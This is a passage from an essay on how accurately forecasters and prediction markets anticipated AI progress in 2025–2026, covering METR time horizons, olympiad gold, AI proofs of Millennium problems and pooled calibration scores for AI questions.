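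Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March she considered the forecast "much too conservative". Her new guess was more than 100 hours. She did not rely much on the 12-hour figure, because its margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Her reasons were that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once and that ten months of the year remained.

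METR's latest measurements suggest that the first forecast was too low and that the second may turn out too high. They were published on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, it is well above 24 hours and close to Cotra's original 80th percentile. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, so at the same rate of growth a model released at the end of December would reach about 85 hours.

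LEAP's forecast probably missed by much more. If the 80% horizon has also doubled every 3.6 months since May, it will reach about 14 hours by the end of 2026, four times the experts' median. It would have passed eight hours in about October, four years before the date the experts' median gave for that.

One reason for these misses is that progress sped up. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The cause is uncertain, although METR thinks AI itself probably contributed. People who extended the 2019–2025 trend could not have seen the speedup in their data, but Cotra's range allowed for it.

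Cotra's forecasts about practical tasks were also too cautious, though by less. In January she listed five tasks, such as finishing a Pokémon game, that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026. She put five harder ones, such as organising a wedding for 100 guests, at 20%. By August, AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks and probably a third, but could not organise the wedding. In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra (2026) estimates that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

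The next AI Digest survey, which closed on January 25, 2026, will allow a better comparison with 2025. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. The questions are about the whole of 2026, so nobody can score the full set yet. Cotra's forecast of $110 billion in annualised revenue for the same three companies also can't be scored until the December figures are out.

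### When the test changes before the deadline

A forecast of a benchmark score can become hard to judge if the benchmark runs out of difficult tasks. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR therefore could not properly measure the 24-hour horizon that Cotra had forecast until it added much longer tasks in November. The forecast's starting point of 4 hours 49 minutes came from the old tasks, so it is hard to compare with measurements from the new ones.

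METR does not test every model, and each time-horizon test takes it at least one to two weeks. That summer it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A forecast of the longest *reported* horizon can therefore turn out too high because the best model went untested. The 2025 RE-Bench result of 1.13 has a similar weakness. It came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better.

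OSWorld's developers update it continuously, which is unusual for a benchmark. In July 2025 they changed most of the tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites. The survey's organisers first recorded a result of 66.3% and later revised it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. Changing how a benchmark is run can also shift its scores. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, models' scores improved significantly in February 2026 when Epoch AI gave them better tools and more room to work. OpenAI stopped rating its models' powers of persuasion altogether in April 2025, so a survey question about that rating never got an answer.

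Forecasts of how fast time horizons will grow are easier to check than forecasts of how long they will be. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results under different assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times are all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons shift by a factor of 2.3. A reported horizon of 24 hours could then be anywhere from 10 to 55 hours.

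Doubling the length of a task does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who extrapolated from progress on the shorter tasks would have overestimated later progress.

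Some forecasters have started to use other measures. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the *AI 2027* forecasters now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because they are less sure what time horizon would show that AI can take over programmers' work.

Data from inside AI companies is another reason to look beyond time horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from other benchmarks that the leading 80% horizon was 26.7 hours by September 2026. On the companies' own work, the equivalent figures were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The comparison is rough, but a gap of more than a hundredfold is too large to come from measurement error alone, and even a perfect forecast of METR's number would leave most of it unexplained. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while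 real work often depends on context and judgement.

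## Why did forecasters expect major milestones in mathematics so much later?

Forecasters probably expected AI's biggest successes in mathematics later than they came because they judged AI by the models they could try and because, for famous unsolved problems, there was no rising score to extrapolate. Some errors were much larger than others. In the week before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, play-money traders on Manifold gave AI about a 40% chance of a gold medal, and two companies then reported gold-medal scores. A week before an Anthropic mathematician released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was still 2035.

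### Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives high-school students six problems to solve in two sessions of four and a half hours each. About one contestant in twelve wins gold. In February 2022, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warnings about advanced AI, quantified their disagreement about the pace of AI progress by estimating the chance that AI would win gold by 2025. Christiano put it below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. A reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* then opened a Manifold market on the question.

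By early 2025 traders were far more optimistic than either of them had been, mainly because Google DeepMind had reported a silver-medal result in July 2024. The table follows two Manifold questions from early 2025 onward. *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* required a gold on the 2025 problems, reported within a month of the contest. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the market on the 2022 bet, gave companies until the end of the year. The spring prices for both come from Manifold's *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO*.

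| Date in 2025 | Gold on the 2025 problems | Gold by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 77% | – |
| April | 68% | 80% |
| May | 52% | 69% |
| June | 45% | 58% |
| July 1 | 44% | – |
| July 9 | 38% | – |
| July 12 | – | 45% |

The 39-point fall on the first question must reflect a change of mind. The price of a release contract should fall as days pass without a launch, but nobody could win gold on the 2025 problems before July, so the passing of time doesn't explain this fall. One trader's comments on Manifold suggest that traders lost confidence because the models they could test were bad at this kind of mathematics. The trader wrote that OpenAI's o3 "completely sucks at olympiads" and pointed out that Google's silver-medal system had needed days instead of hours.

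The contest took place on July 15 and 16. Right after the closing ceremony, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, and Google DeepMind announced its own gold the following Monday, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. The January price of 77% gets a Brier score of 0.05, and the price of 38% six days before the contest gets 0.38. An event with a 38% chance isn't very surprising when it happens, but these traders did worse as the date came closer, the opposite of what happened with GPT-5 and GPT-6.

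Christiano had explained before the contest why 8% now looked low. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in his own field, and that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had also pictured the winner as a specialised theorem prover that got lucky in an easy year, and thought it very unlikely that a language model could do hard combinatorics. OpenAI's model was instead a general-purpose language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary prose.

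The wording of Metaculus' question makes its forecasts harder to score. *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) had a median of 2026 in March 2025, from 284 forecasters, with the middle half running from 2025 to 2028. The July gold medals did not count because neither model was open-source. In August the question was still open, with a median of August 15, 2026, but that date does not show that the crowd missed the olympiad result.

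A smaller group on Metaculus became slightly more pessimistic in the first half of 2025, as Manifold's traders did. In December 2024, the median forecast from 15 people on Metaculus' question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* was November 2025. By July 4, the median was January 10, 2026, according to Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023).

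The equivalent milestone in programming also came earlier than forecast. qumeric (2022) asked about the informatics contest in *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*. The final forecast from 41 forecasters was November 28, 2025, but the question resolved as February 3, 2025, almost ten months earlier.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from those that don't matter for prime numbers, lie on a single line. This limits how irregularly the primes can be spread. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Independent mathematicians announced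 the next day that the steps were valid.

*Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that a Metaculus question on when someone would resolve the hypothesis had a central estimate of 2035 only days before the announcement. As recently as July, the estimate had been in the 2040s. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by Yudkowsky that matches the 2035 figure: "Forecasters still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier."

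Most other forecasts from the preceding year also predicted dates that were too late. They come from separate questions with different rules, so they don't form a single trend.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Metaculus, a group of questions on all six open Millennium problems: median December 2059 for Riemann |
| February 2026 | Manifold: 25% for a proof by 2028 |
| June 2026 | Manifold: 42% that AI settles it before 2035 |
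| July 2026 | Metaculus: median in the 2040s |
| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus: median 2035 |

The November 2025 figure appears beside the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). The 25% comes from Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, and 20 of those 25 percentage points were for a collaboration between humans and AI. The 42% comes from Coinrithm, a site that collects market prices.

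A median of 2035 allows for an early proof. If the chance is the same every day, that median implies about a 7% chance within a year and 0.9% within 40 days. Mowshowitz shows a much lower forecast by Claude, which gave 0.05% for a 40-day window and warned that anything above 0.5% would be "badly miscalibrated". Claude later identified its biggest error as not asking why somebody wanted to know. A question about an unlikely event in the next few weeks is some evidence that the event may have already happened.

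Experts outside the forecasting sites were no more accurate. When the olympiad results came out in July 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by Willison (2025), asked whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not." According to Häggström, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested 2050 about a month before the proof.

### Did forecasts move after Navier–Stokes?

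The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for a moving fluid can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research overshadowed the announcement.

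In 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium problem by 2040, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. The top quarter of experts said at least 81%, and the bottom quarter 30% or less. The event has since happened, so the 60% forecast is hard to call wrong, and its Brier score would be 0.16. But it gave little indication of how soon the event would happen. If the yearly chance stayed constant over the 15 years, 60% would imply about a 6% chance in the first year, and 81% about 10%. If the experts expected AI to improve steadily, they must have put even less on the first year.

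Metaculus forecasters were similarly late. In November 2025, 61 of them gave a median date of September 2031 for the next Millennium problem to be solved, with a lower quartile of October 2028. But an earlier group of 182 people gave a 58% chance on Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which had closed by January 2025. The newer group's lower quartile implies a chance of less than 25%. The earlier group therefore leaned towards an early date, although probably without knowing that AI would be the reason.

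After Navier–Stokes, forecasts for the remaining problems seem to have moved less than they should have. The Metaculus date for the Riemann hypothesis moved at least five years earlier between July and mid-November, but it's impossible to say how much of that shift came from OpenAI's announcement, because there was other news in the same period. Anthropic had published a partial result on the zeta function in August, and on October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem.

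Real-money traders had apparently reacted very little. Kalshi lists contracts on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve. About ten weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, traders still put the chance of a resolution before 2028 at 5%. Within a week of the Riemann proof, they put it above 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low and 50% too high. He also objects to the 16% chance that traders gave to a verified answer in the 37 days left in 2026. If he is right, traders ignored two large pieces of evidence and then overreacted to a third.

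### What could explain the late dates?

**Unreleased models** produced all three results. OpenAI said in July 2025 that it would not release anything with its olympiad model's mathematical ability for several months (Willison reproduces the post). The Navier–Stokes model was "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", which was released five days before the announcement. There was also little time for news to leak. OpenAI began work on Navier–Stokes on September 1, a week before it announced the result, and Alpöge's timeline of the Riemann proof runs from an OpenAI result of October 6 to November 16.

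Traders knew that companies had better models than the ones they had released. On July 9, 2025, Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* stood at 12%, while the price for gold by any model was 38%. Traders therefore placed roughly two thirds of the chance of gold on an unreleased model, though only nine people had traded in the first market. They had no way to tell how good the unreleased models were, and they seem to have relied too heavily on the public ones.

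This explanation accounts well for the error on the olympiad, but not for most of the error on Riemann. Companies' internal models are usually months ahead of their public ones. Forecasters who saw them in the summer of 2026 might have moved their forecasts forward by a year or two, but a forecast that named a date in the 2040s was wrong by more than a decade.

**The lack of an intermediate score** seems to explain the difference between the two cases better. Before the olympiad, forecasters could track AI's progress on easier tests. In *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the company says top humans need about 0.1 minutes per problem for grade-school arithmetic, one minute for a harder benchmark, ten for a US qualifying contest and 100 for the olympiad. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted just before the contest that Google's earlier system had already set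 a high baseline. With this evidence, forecasters ended up near even odds.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no intermediate scores like those on a benchmark. The closest thing to a score appeared in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published on August 10. Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Even a share of 100% would not prove the hypothesis, because the share is a limiting proportion that allows exceptions, and a single exception would make the hypothesis false. Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, but the proof came 102 days after the August 10 publication.

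A forecaster could have tracked how many other open problems AI was solving and how famous they were. As Yudkowsky concedes, though, it was reasonable before November to suspect that AI was solving only the problems that happened to suit it.

Some forecasters relied on **human history**, which is a poor guide once something other than humans does the work. A trader on Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved* counted one solution in 500 years of combined time on the problems and estimated a 9% chance of another before 2030. Litt was also cautious in 2025, partly because olympiad contestants spend an hour and a half on a problem, while good research takes people months or years.

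Most forecasters, however, already expected much faster progress than historical rates implied. The market that trader commented on was at 47% in April 2025. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 166 years in 2025. A crude historical rule is that a problem will stay open for about as long as it already has, which would put a solution near 2190. The Metaculus median was 2059, about 130 years sooner. Forecasters may have started from history and adjusted too little, or they may simply have underestimated AI, but we can't tell which from these numbers.

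**Thin participation** makes a forecast erratic rather than late. The 2059 date came from 21 people. Only 14 had answered Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) by January 2025, and they gave a 39% chance that an AI working alone would settle a Millennium problem before 2030. By August, 18 people had answered, and the forecast had fallen to 27%. AI had won olympiad gold in between, so the fall probably reflects who joined more than it reflects the evidence.

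Larger crowds did not do noticeably better. The market on the 2022 bet had around 2,900 traders and stood at 45% three days before the contest. The much more accurate January price on the other market was set by 52 people. The 16 traders who gave a 25% chance of a Riemann proof by 2028 were also closer than the Metaculus group, though there was so little trading that one person could have set that price.

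Weak incentives to update forecasts probably explain some of the staleness on Metaculus. The Community Prediction gives newer forecasts more weight, but that can't help much if few people return to a question they expect to stay open for decades. Mowshowitz makes the same point and assumes that forecasters' real expectation in November was somewhat earlier than 2035, "but not anything like 2026".

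Market incentives, by contrast, should have favored earlier forecasts. In June 2026, anyone who expected an early proof could have bought Yes at 42 cents on Manifold's "before 2035" contract and more than doubled their stake by winter. Someone who bought No would have had to wait until 2035 to be paid, which should have pushed the price of Yes up. Traders still priced an early proof too low, so they must mostly have believed it was unlikely.

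### Milestones that forecasters rightly doubted

Choosing only milestones that AI reached would make every forecaster look too cautious. These are four claims that did not come true.

| Claim | Forecast | People |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | 0.8% | 75 |
| AI writes out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2025 | 1% | 178 |
| A model already published before the 2025 olympiad wins gold on it | 12% | 9 |
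| OpenAI is first to prove the Riemann hypothesis, before 2027 | 3% | 38 |

The first forecast is from Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*. Manifold's play-money version, *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, resolved No. The second forecast is from Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) differs slightly from the third forecast's question because it covers models that the public could use, and it also resolved No.

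All four forecasts have excellent Brier scores, but two or three of them took little skill. Somebody who answered 1% to every question about AI and famous problems would have done just as well until September 2026. The score in the last row is particularly generous, since traders on Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* were right in April 2026 only because another company found the first proof.

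The 12% that traders gave already published models is more impressive, because they correctly saw that those models were not good enough. But they underestimated the private models by judging them from the public ones.

### Solved, but not resolved

Many forecasting questions about the Millennium Prize Problems depend on what journals or the Clay Institute decide, which can come years after a proof. Under the institute's rules, a proof must be published in a refereed journal or similar outlet, then at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must broadly accept it, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the institute announced the award in 2010.

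The Clay Mathematics Institute has said that it will not hurry for AI. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), it wrote that the problem had "apparently been settled" and called its own process "deliberately unhurried". According to MathWorld, the institute still labels the problem "Active". On December 4 it went further in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), which welcomes the Riemann proof but describes the journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" as "arduous". The institute acknowledges that its rules predate modern proof checkers but argues that they were always about acceptance through understanding as well as correctness, so a computer's certificate that 17 million lines are valid isn't enough for the prize.

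Forecasts that depend on the prize look later than forecasts of a proof should, even from people who expect the same events. They can also contain errors of their own. In June 2026 a copy of a Kalshi market, Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, gave these prices:

| Award before | Price | Latest publication date under the two-year rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | End of 2024 |
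| 2028 | 13% | End of 2025 |
| 2029 | 33% | End of 2026 |
| 2030 | 38% | End of 2027 |
| 2035 | 58% | End of 2032 |

No solution to a remaining problem had been published in a journal by the end of 2025, so the 13% should have been close to zero unless traders expected the institute to make an exception to its rules. At an interest rate of 4%, the interest traders lose while their money is tied up explains only about six of those percentage points. Many traders had probably not checked how the prize works.

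Kalshi's contract also excludes a "counterexample or disproof". OpenAI proved that fluid equations can break down. The Clay Institute's statement of the problem accepts such a proof as a solution, but it might not count under a strict reading of Kalshi's rules. Either way, the contract for an award before 2028 will almost certainly settle No. If it does, its June price will earn a Brier score of 0.02, where 0 is perfect, even though AI settled two of the problems within six months.

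## How well calibrated are forecasts on AI questions overall?

The evidence is too old and too limited for a confident answer. The latest pooled scores for AI questions alone seem to date from 2023, and most of them come from Metaculus. Its forecasters did only slightly better on yes-or-no AI questions than someone who gave every question the same probability, and their ranges for numeric questions were too narrow. The 94% accuracy that some press reports credit to Polymarket covers all topics and is high mainly because the outcomes of most contracts were hardly in doubt.

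### The 2023 scores from Metaculus

In 2023 Metaculus scored every AI question that had resolved on its site. On 64 yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.207. On 88 numeric questions it had a CRPS of 0.096. Lower is better for both scores. Metaculus was replying to a claim, based on a score of 0.237 from a smaller set of questions, that its AI forecasts were "near chance".

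A score of 0.207 does not by itself show poor forecasting. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives an event probability p expects a score of p(1 − p), which is above 0.207 for any p between 30% and 70%. If half the questions were coin flips and the other half had a 20% chance of Yes, the best possible forecaster would average (0.25 + 0.16)/2, or about 0.205.

Metaculus compared the crowd with someone who always says 50% and scores 0.25, which is too easy a test. Most forecasting questions resolve No, including about 70% of those on the site's main feed, according to Metaculus. On such a set, someone who always said 30% would score 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, almost the same as the crowd. The AI questions were probably a little more balanced. In a slightly smaller set from March 2023, about 37% had resolved Yes, so always saying 37% would score 0.23. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the crowd,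 because nobody knows the share of Yes answers in advance, but the crowd's advantage was small either way.

The numeric result looks stronger, but its baseline is also easy to beat. Spreading probability evenly over all the permitted values gives a CRPS of 0.172, so the crowd's 0.096 was 44% better, and Metaculus calculated that luck would produce such a lead less than 0.1% of the time. But suppose a question asks for the year's best score on a benchmark, anywhere from 0 to 100%, when the record is 60% and the result is 70%. An even spread from 0 to 100% gets a CRPS of 0.123, while an even spread from 60% to 100% gets 0.058, so knowing only that records don't fall improves the score by 53%.

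So the study refuted the claim that the forecasts were worthless, but it could not establish that they were well calibrated. Metaculus acknowledged this and also warned that a good average would not guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question, because the questions covered funding, laws and export controls as well as what AI could do.

### A year before the answer

Metaculus's records from early 2023 show how the Community Prediction's Brier score changed with the time left before a question resolved.

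| Time before resolution | AI questions | Score on AI | All questions | Score on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 1,710 | 0.092 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 1,463 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 777 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 334 | 0.145 |

A year ahead, the crowd did no better on AI questions than someone who always said 50%, but that result is based on only 13 questions. If 13 unrelated events each had a 30% chance, there would be about a one in six chance that a forecaster who correctly said 30% for all of them would get a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%.

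The rows also cover different questions, because only questions that stayed open for at least a year have a forecast from a year before the end. The scores may get worse down the table partly because the questions that stayed open longer were harder. A fair test would score the same questions from a year out to the end.

The gap between AI and other subjects is better supported. Even at resolution, the crowd's score on AI questions was more than twice its score on all questions. That could mean people forecast AI badly, or that AI questions were harder than average.

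Metaculus also calculated the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to forecasters with good records and moved the result away from 50%. It scored 0.107 on the same 13 questions a year ahead. This suggests that some forecasters knew much more than the median reflected, though again on very few questions. Over the 64 questions in Metaculus's own study, its lead was smaller, at 0.182 against 0.207 for the ordinary median, and on numeric questions it did slightly worse than the median. Metaculus noted that the crowd had been overconfident on the numeric questions it got most wrong, so making the forecast more extreme added to the error.

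### Too confident in both directions

By mid-2021, 16 numeric AI questions on Metaculus had resolved in a way that showed whether progress was faster or slower than expected. If the forecasts made a quarter of the way through each question's life were well calibrated, about eight of the results should have fallen in the middle half of the forecast range. Only two did, and both were for questions about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated crowd would do that badly only about once in 500 tries. Eight results showed faster progress than forecast and eight showed slower, so the forecasters were overconfident but not biased toward faster or slower progress.

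Forecasts on yes-or-no questions were biased toward yes. Metaculus had 41 resolved questions on whether some AI development would happen by a given date, and the forecasts implied that 17 or 18 of them would come true. Only 11 did. Yet the crowd's Brier score on its yes-or-no AI questions was 0.203, almost exactly what a perfectly calibrated crowd would have expected from the same probabilities. A Brier score can therefore look right when the forecasts are biased. For example, someone who says 50% every time gets the same score whether half of the events happen or none do.

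Manifold traders have a similar bias toward Yes across all subjects. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* reports that Yes prices there are about 8 points too high early in a market's life, 6 points at the midpoint and 1 point near the end.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed a later set of Metaculus forecasts, covering 69 resolved questions that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. The forecasts showed no bias overall, but forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both the growth of computing power and the number of new papers. Overestimates were usually large, with the result falling below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th.

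The tournament offered prize money, but this did not obviously improve the forecasts. About 70% of them beat a forecast that spread probability evenly over the permitted values. Their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on the site. Higher scores are better, and an even spread scores zero. Prieto found no clear link between accuracy and either the time until a question resolved or the number of forecasters. Some of the questions were poor measures of AI progress. Several were about a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

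Experts did about as well in a 2016 survey. Levermore (2023) checked their median forecasts for narrow tasks and found a Brier score of 0.21. The experts had expected nine of the milestones by then, and ten had happened. To test for bias, Levermore shifted all the forecasts by a factor of 1.5, which worsened the score to 0.26 when the shift was later and 0.29 when it was earlier. The experts' timing was therefore about right on average, though these forecasts come from a single survey.

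### How many separate tests are there?

Across the 41 questions, the crowd expected 17 or 18 developments, and 11 happened. This is weaker evidence of bias than it would be if the questions were independent, because a chip shortage or a better training method can change the answers to many AI questions at once. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would see 11 or fewer come true only 2.5% of the time.

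Suppose the outcomes of any two questions have a correlation of just 0.05. The variance of the total number of Yes answers is then multiplied by

1 + (n − 1)ρ = 1 + 40 × 0.05 = 3,

where n is the number of questions and ρ is the correlation. The 41 questions are worth about 14 independent ones, and the chance of 11 or fewer Yes answers rises from 2.5% to about 12%. A correlation too small for anyone to notice is enough to turn a significant result into an unremarkable one.

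Outcomes of contracts on the same launch are much more closely connected. Consider a hypothetical set of 60 release contracts, with 12 on each of five launches, all priced at 75 cents. The table shows how many independent contracts they are equivalent to, and how far the share that resolves Yes could differ from 75% by chance.

| Correlation within a launch | Equivalent independent contracts | Margin of error |
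|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | ±11 points |
| 0.2 | 19 | ±20 points |
| 0.5 | 9 | ±28 points |
| 1 | 5 | ±38 points |

At a correlation of 0.5, the forecasts could be perfectly calibrated even if only half of the 60 contracts came true. Real contracts can be even less informative. Polymarket's twelve contracts on GPT-5 all depended on one launch date, and the 684 ranges in AI Digest's survey depended on five results. The calculation also treats the five launches as independent, although a general speed-up in AI research would bring all of them forward.

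Recording the same forecast every day has a similar effect. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares superforecasters with Polymarket on central banks' interest-rate decisions. Over 1,756 daily forecasts, the superforecasters had an average score of 0.135 against Polymarket's 0.159, where lower is better. But all the forecasts for one meeting share one outcome, so the number of meetings matters far more than the number of days. Good Judgment also has an interest in the result, because it sells superforecasters' predictions. The paper's method is still better than comparing two sites' overall averages, because both sides forecast the same events.

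### Newer scores that leave AI out

No one appears to have published a pooled score for AI questions alone on Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket or Kalshi since 2023. Analysts now have far more data, but they usually sort it into categories too broad to isolate AI. Le, for example, puts technology launches on Polymarket under "Other", along with celebrity events and memes.

The closest figures for Polymarket cover technology contracts, a category that includes much besides AI. They come from an unsigned analysis, *Polymarket's Binary Markets Are Well-Calibrated. Here's What "92% Accuracy" Misses*, which counts a forecast as correct if the price was above 50 cents and the answer was Yes, or below 50 cents and the answer was No. Among technology contracts priced between 10 and 90 cents the day before they settled, forecasts were correct for 81.7% of 62 simple yes-or-no contracts and 72.3% of 115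 contracts from markets with several possible winners. Sampling error alone gives the first figure a range of about 72% to 91%.

The same analysis found that calibration differed between the two types of contract. Across all subjects, yes-or-no contracts priced at 70 to 80 cents came true 82.5% of the time, so they were underpriced. In markets with several possible winners, contracts priced at 40 to 50 cents won only 38.8% of the time, so they were overpriced. Polymarket's monthly "best AI model" markets also have several possible winners, so a company priced at 45 cents may have a somewhat lower chance than the price implies. There are too few technology contracts to check whether the pattern holds for AI.

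Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, gives another comparison, using scores from Brier.fyi, a site that matches questions on the same event across platforms. On science, technology and health, at the midpoint of each market's life, Polymarket scored better, with 0.103 on about 28 markets against Kalshi's 0.192 on about 37. The two sets of markets only partly overlap, so the gap does not show that Polymarket forecasts these topics better. The builder of Brier.fyi, wasabipesto, reported in *Calibration City* that Metaculus was the most accurate platform on scientific topics.

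Accuracy has not obviously improved as the exchanges have grown. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) examined 6,797 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on subjects that might inform a decision, only dozens of which were about AI. Accuracy across the whole set improved until early 2025 but has not improved since. Contracts with more trading were more accurate only among those that lasted at least 90 days.

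Some of the data needed to score forecasts on AI questions alone is already public. RAND closed its forecasting platform, which covered technology, geopolitics and policy, but left an archive of 298 scored questions with the crowd's forecast over the life of each. Somebody could pick out the AI questions and calculate the score.

### Is Polymarket 94% accurate?

The 94% accuracy figure for Polymarket comes from a dashboard by the data analyst Alex McCullough. ForkLog's *Polymarket's Prediction Accuracy Rated at 94% by Expert* reports accuracy of 94.1% four hours before a market closed and around 90% a month before.

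Even 90% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a price counts as accurate if it was on the right side of 50 cents, whether by one cent or by 49. High accuracy is very easy to reach in markets with many candidates. For example, a market on which company will have the best AI model might have separate contracts for 30 companies. If traders price one company at 60 cents and the rest far below 50, and a different company wins, the prices are wrong about the favourite and the winner but right about the other 28, which is 93% accuracy.

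The Polymarket analysis has enough detail to show how far this affects the overall figure. Of 68,888 contracts in markets with several possible winners, about 75% had a price below 10 cents or above 90 the day before they settled. In the remaining quarter, prices were on the right side of 50 cents about 74% of the time. If 98% of the near-certain contracts were correct, the total is

0.75 × 98% + 0.25 × 74% = 92%,

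which matches the headline in the analysis's title. At the same success rates, reaching 94% takes only a larger share of near-certain contracts, five in six instead of three in four.

Someone who knew nothing about the candidates could come close to these figures by always answering No. Polymarket had 93,876 contracts in 13,160 such markets, about seven for each winner, so No would be right about 86% of the time. Among the contested contracts, No was right 68% of the time, only six points below the market's 74%.

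The market's accuracy mostly depends on how many contracts were priced near 50 cents, so it doesn't show that the prices were bad. Even with perfect calibration, contracts priced at 60 cents resolve No four times in ten. Given the spread of contested prices, perfect calibration would have produced an accuracy of about 72%, slightly less than the market achieved.

Polymarket's own figures show how the mix of contracts affects measured accuracy. In a February 2026 copy of its page *How accurate is Polymarket?*, accuracy was 91.9% a month ahead but only 88.2% a day ahead. Traders almost certainly knew at least as much on the last day, so the two figures must cover different contracts. Only contracts open for at least a month have a month-ahead price, and many of them were probably long shots. Bankless' *Polymarket Beats the Odds* gives McCullough's example of a contract on Gavin Newsom becoming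 president in 2024, which stayed open for months after the answer was clear. By August, the page listed accuracy as 90.1% a month ahead and 96.3% a day ahead.

### How the choice of questions changes the score

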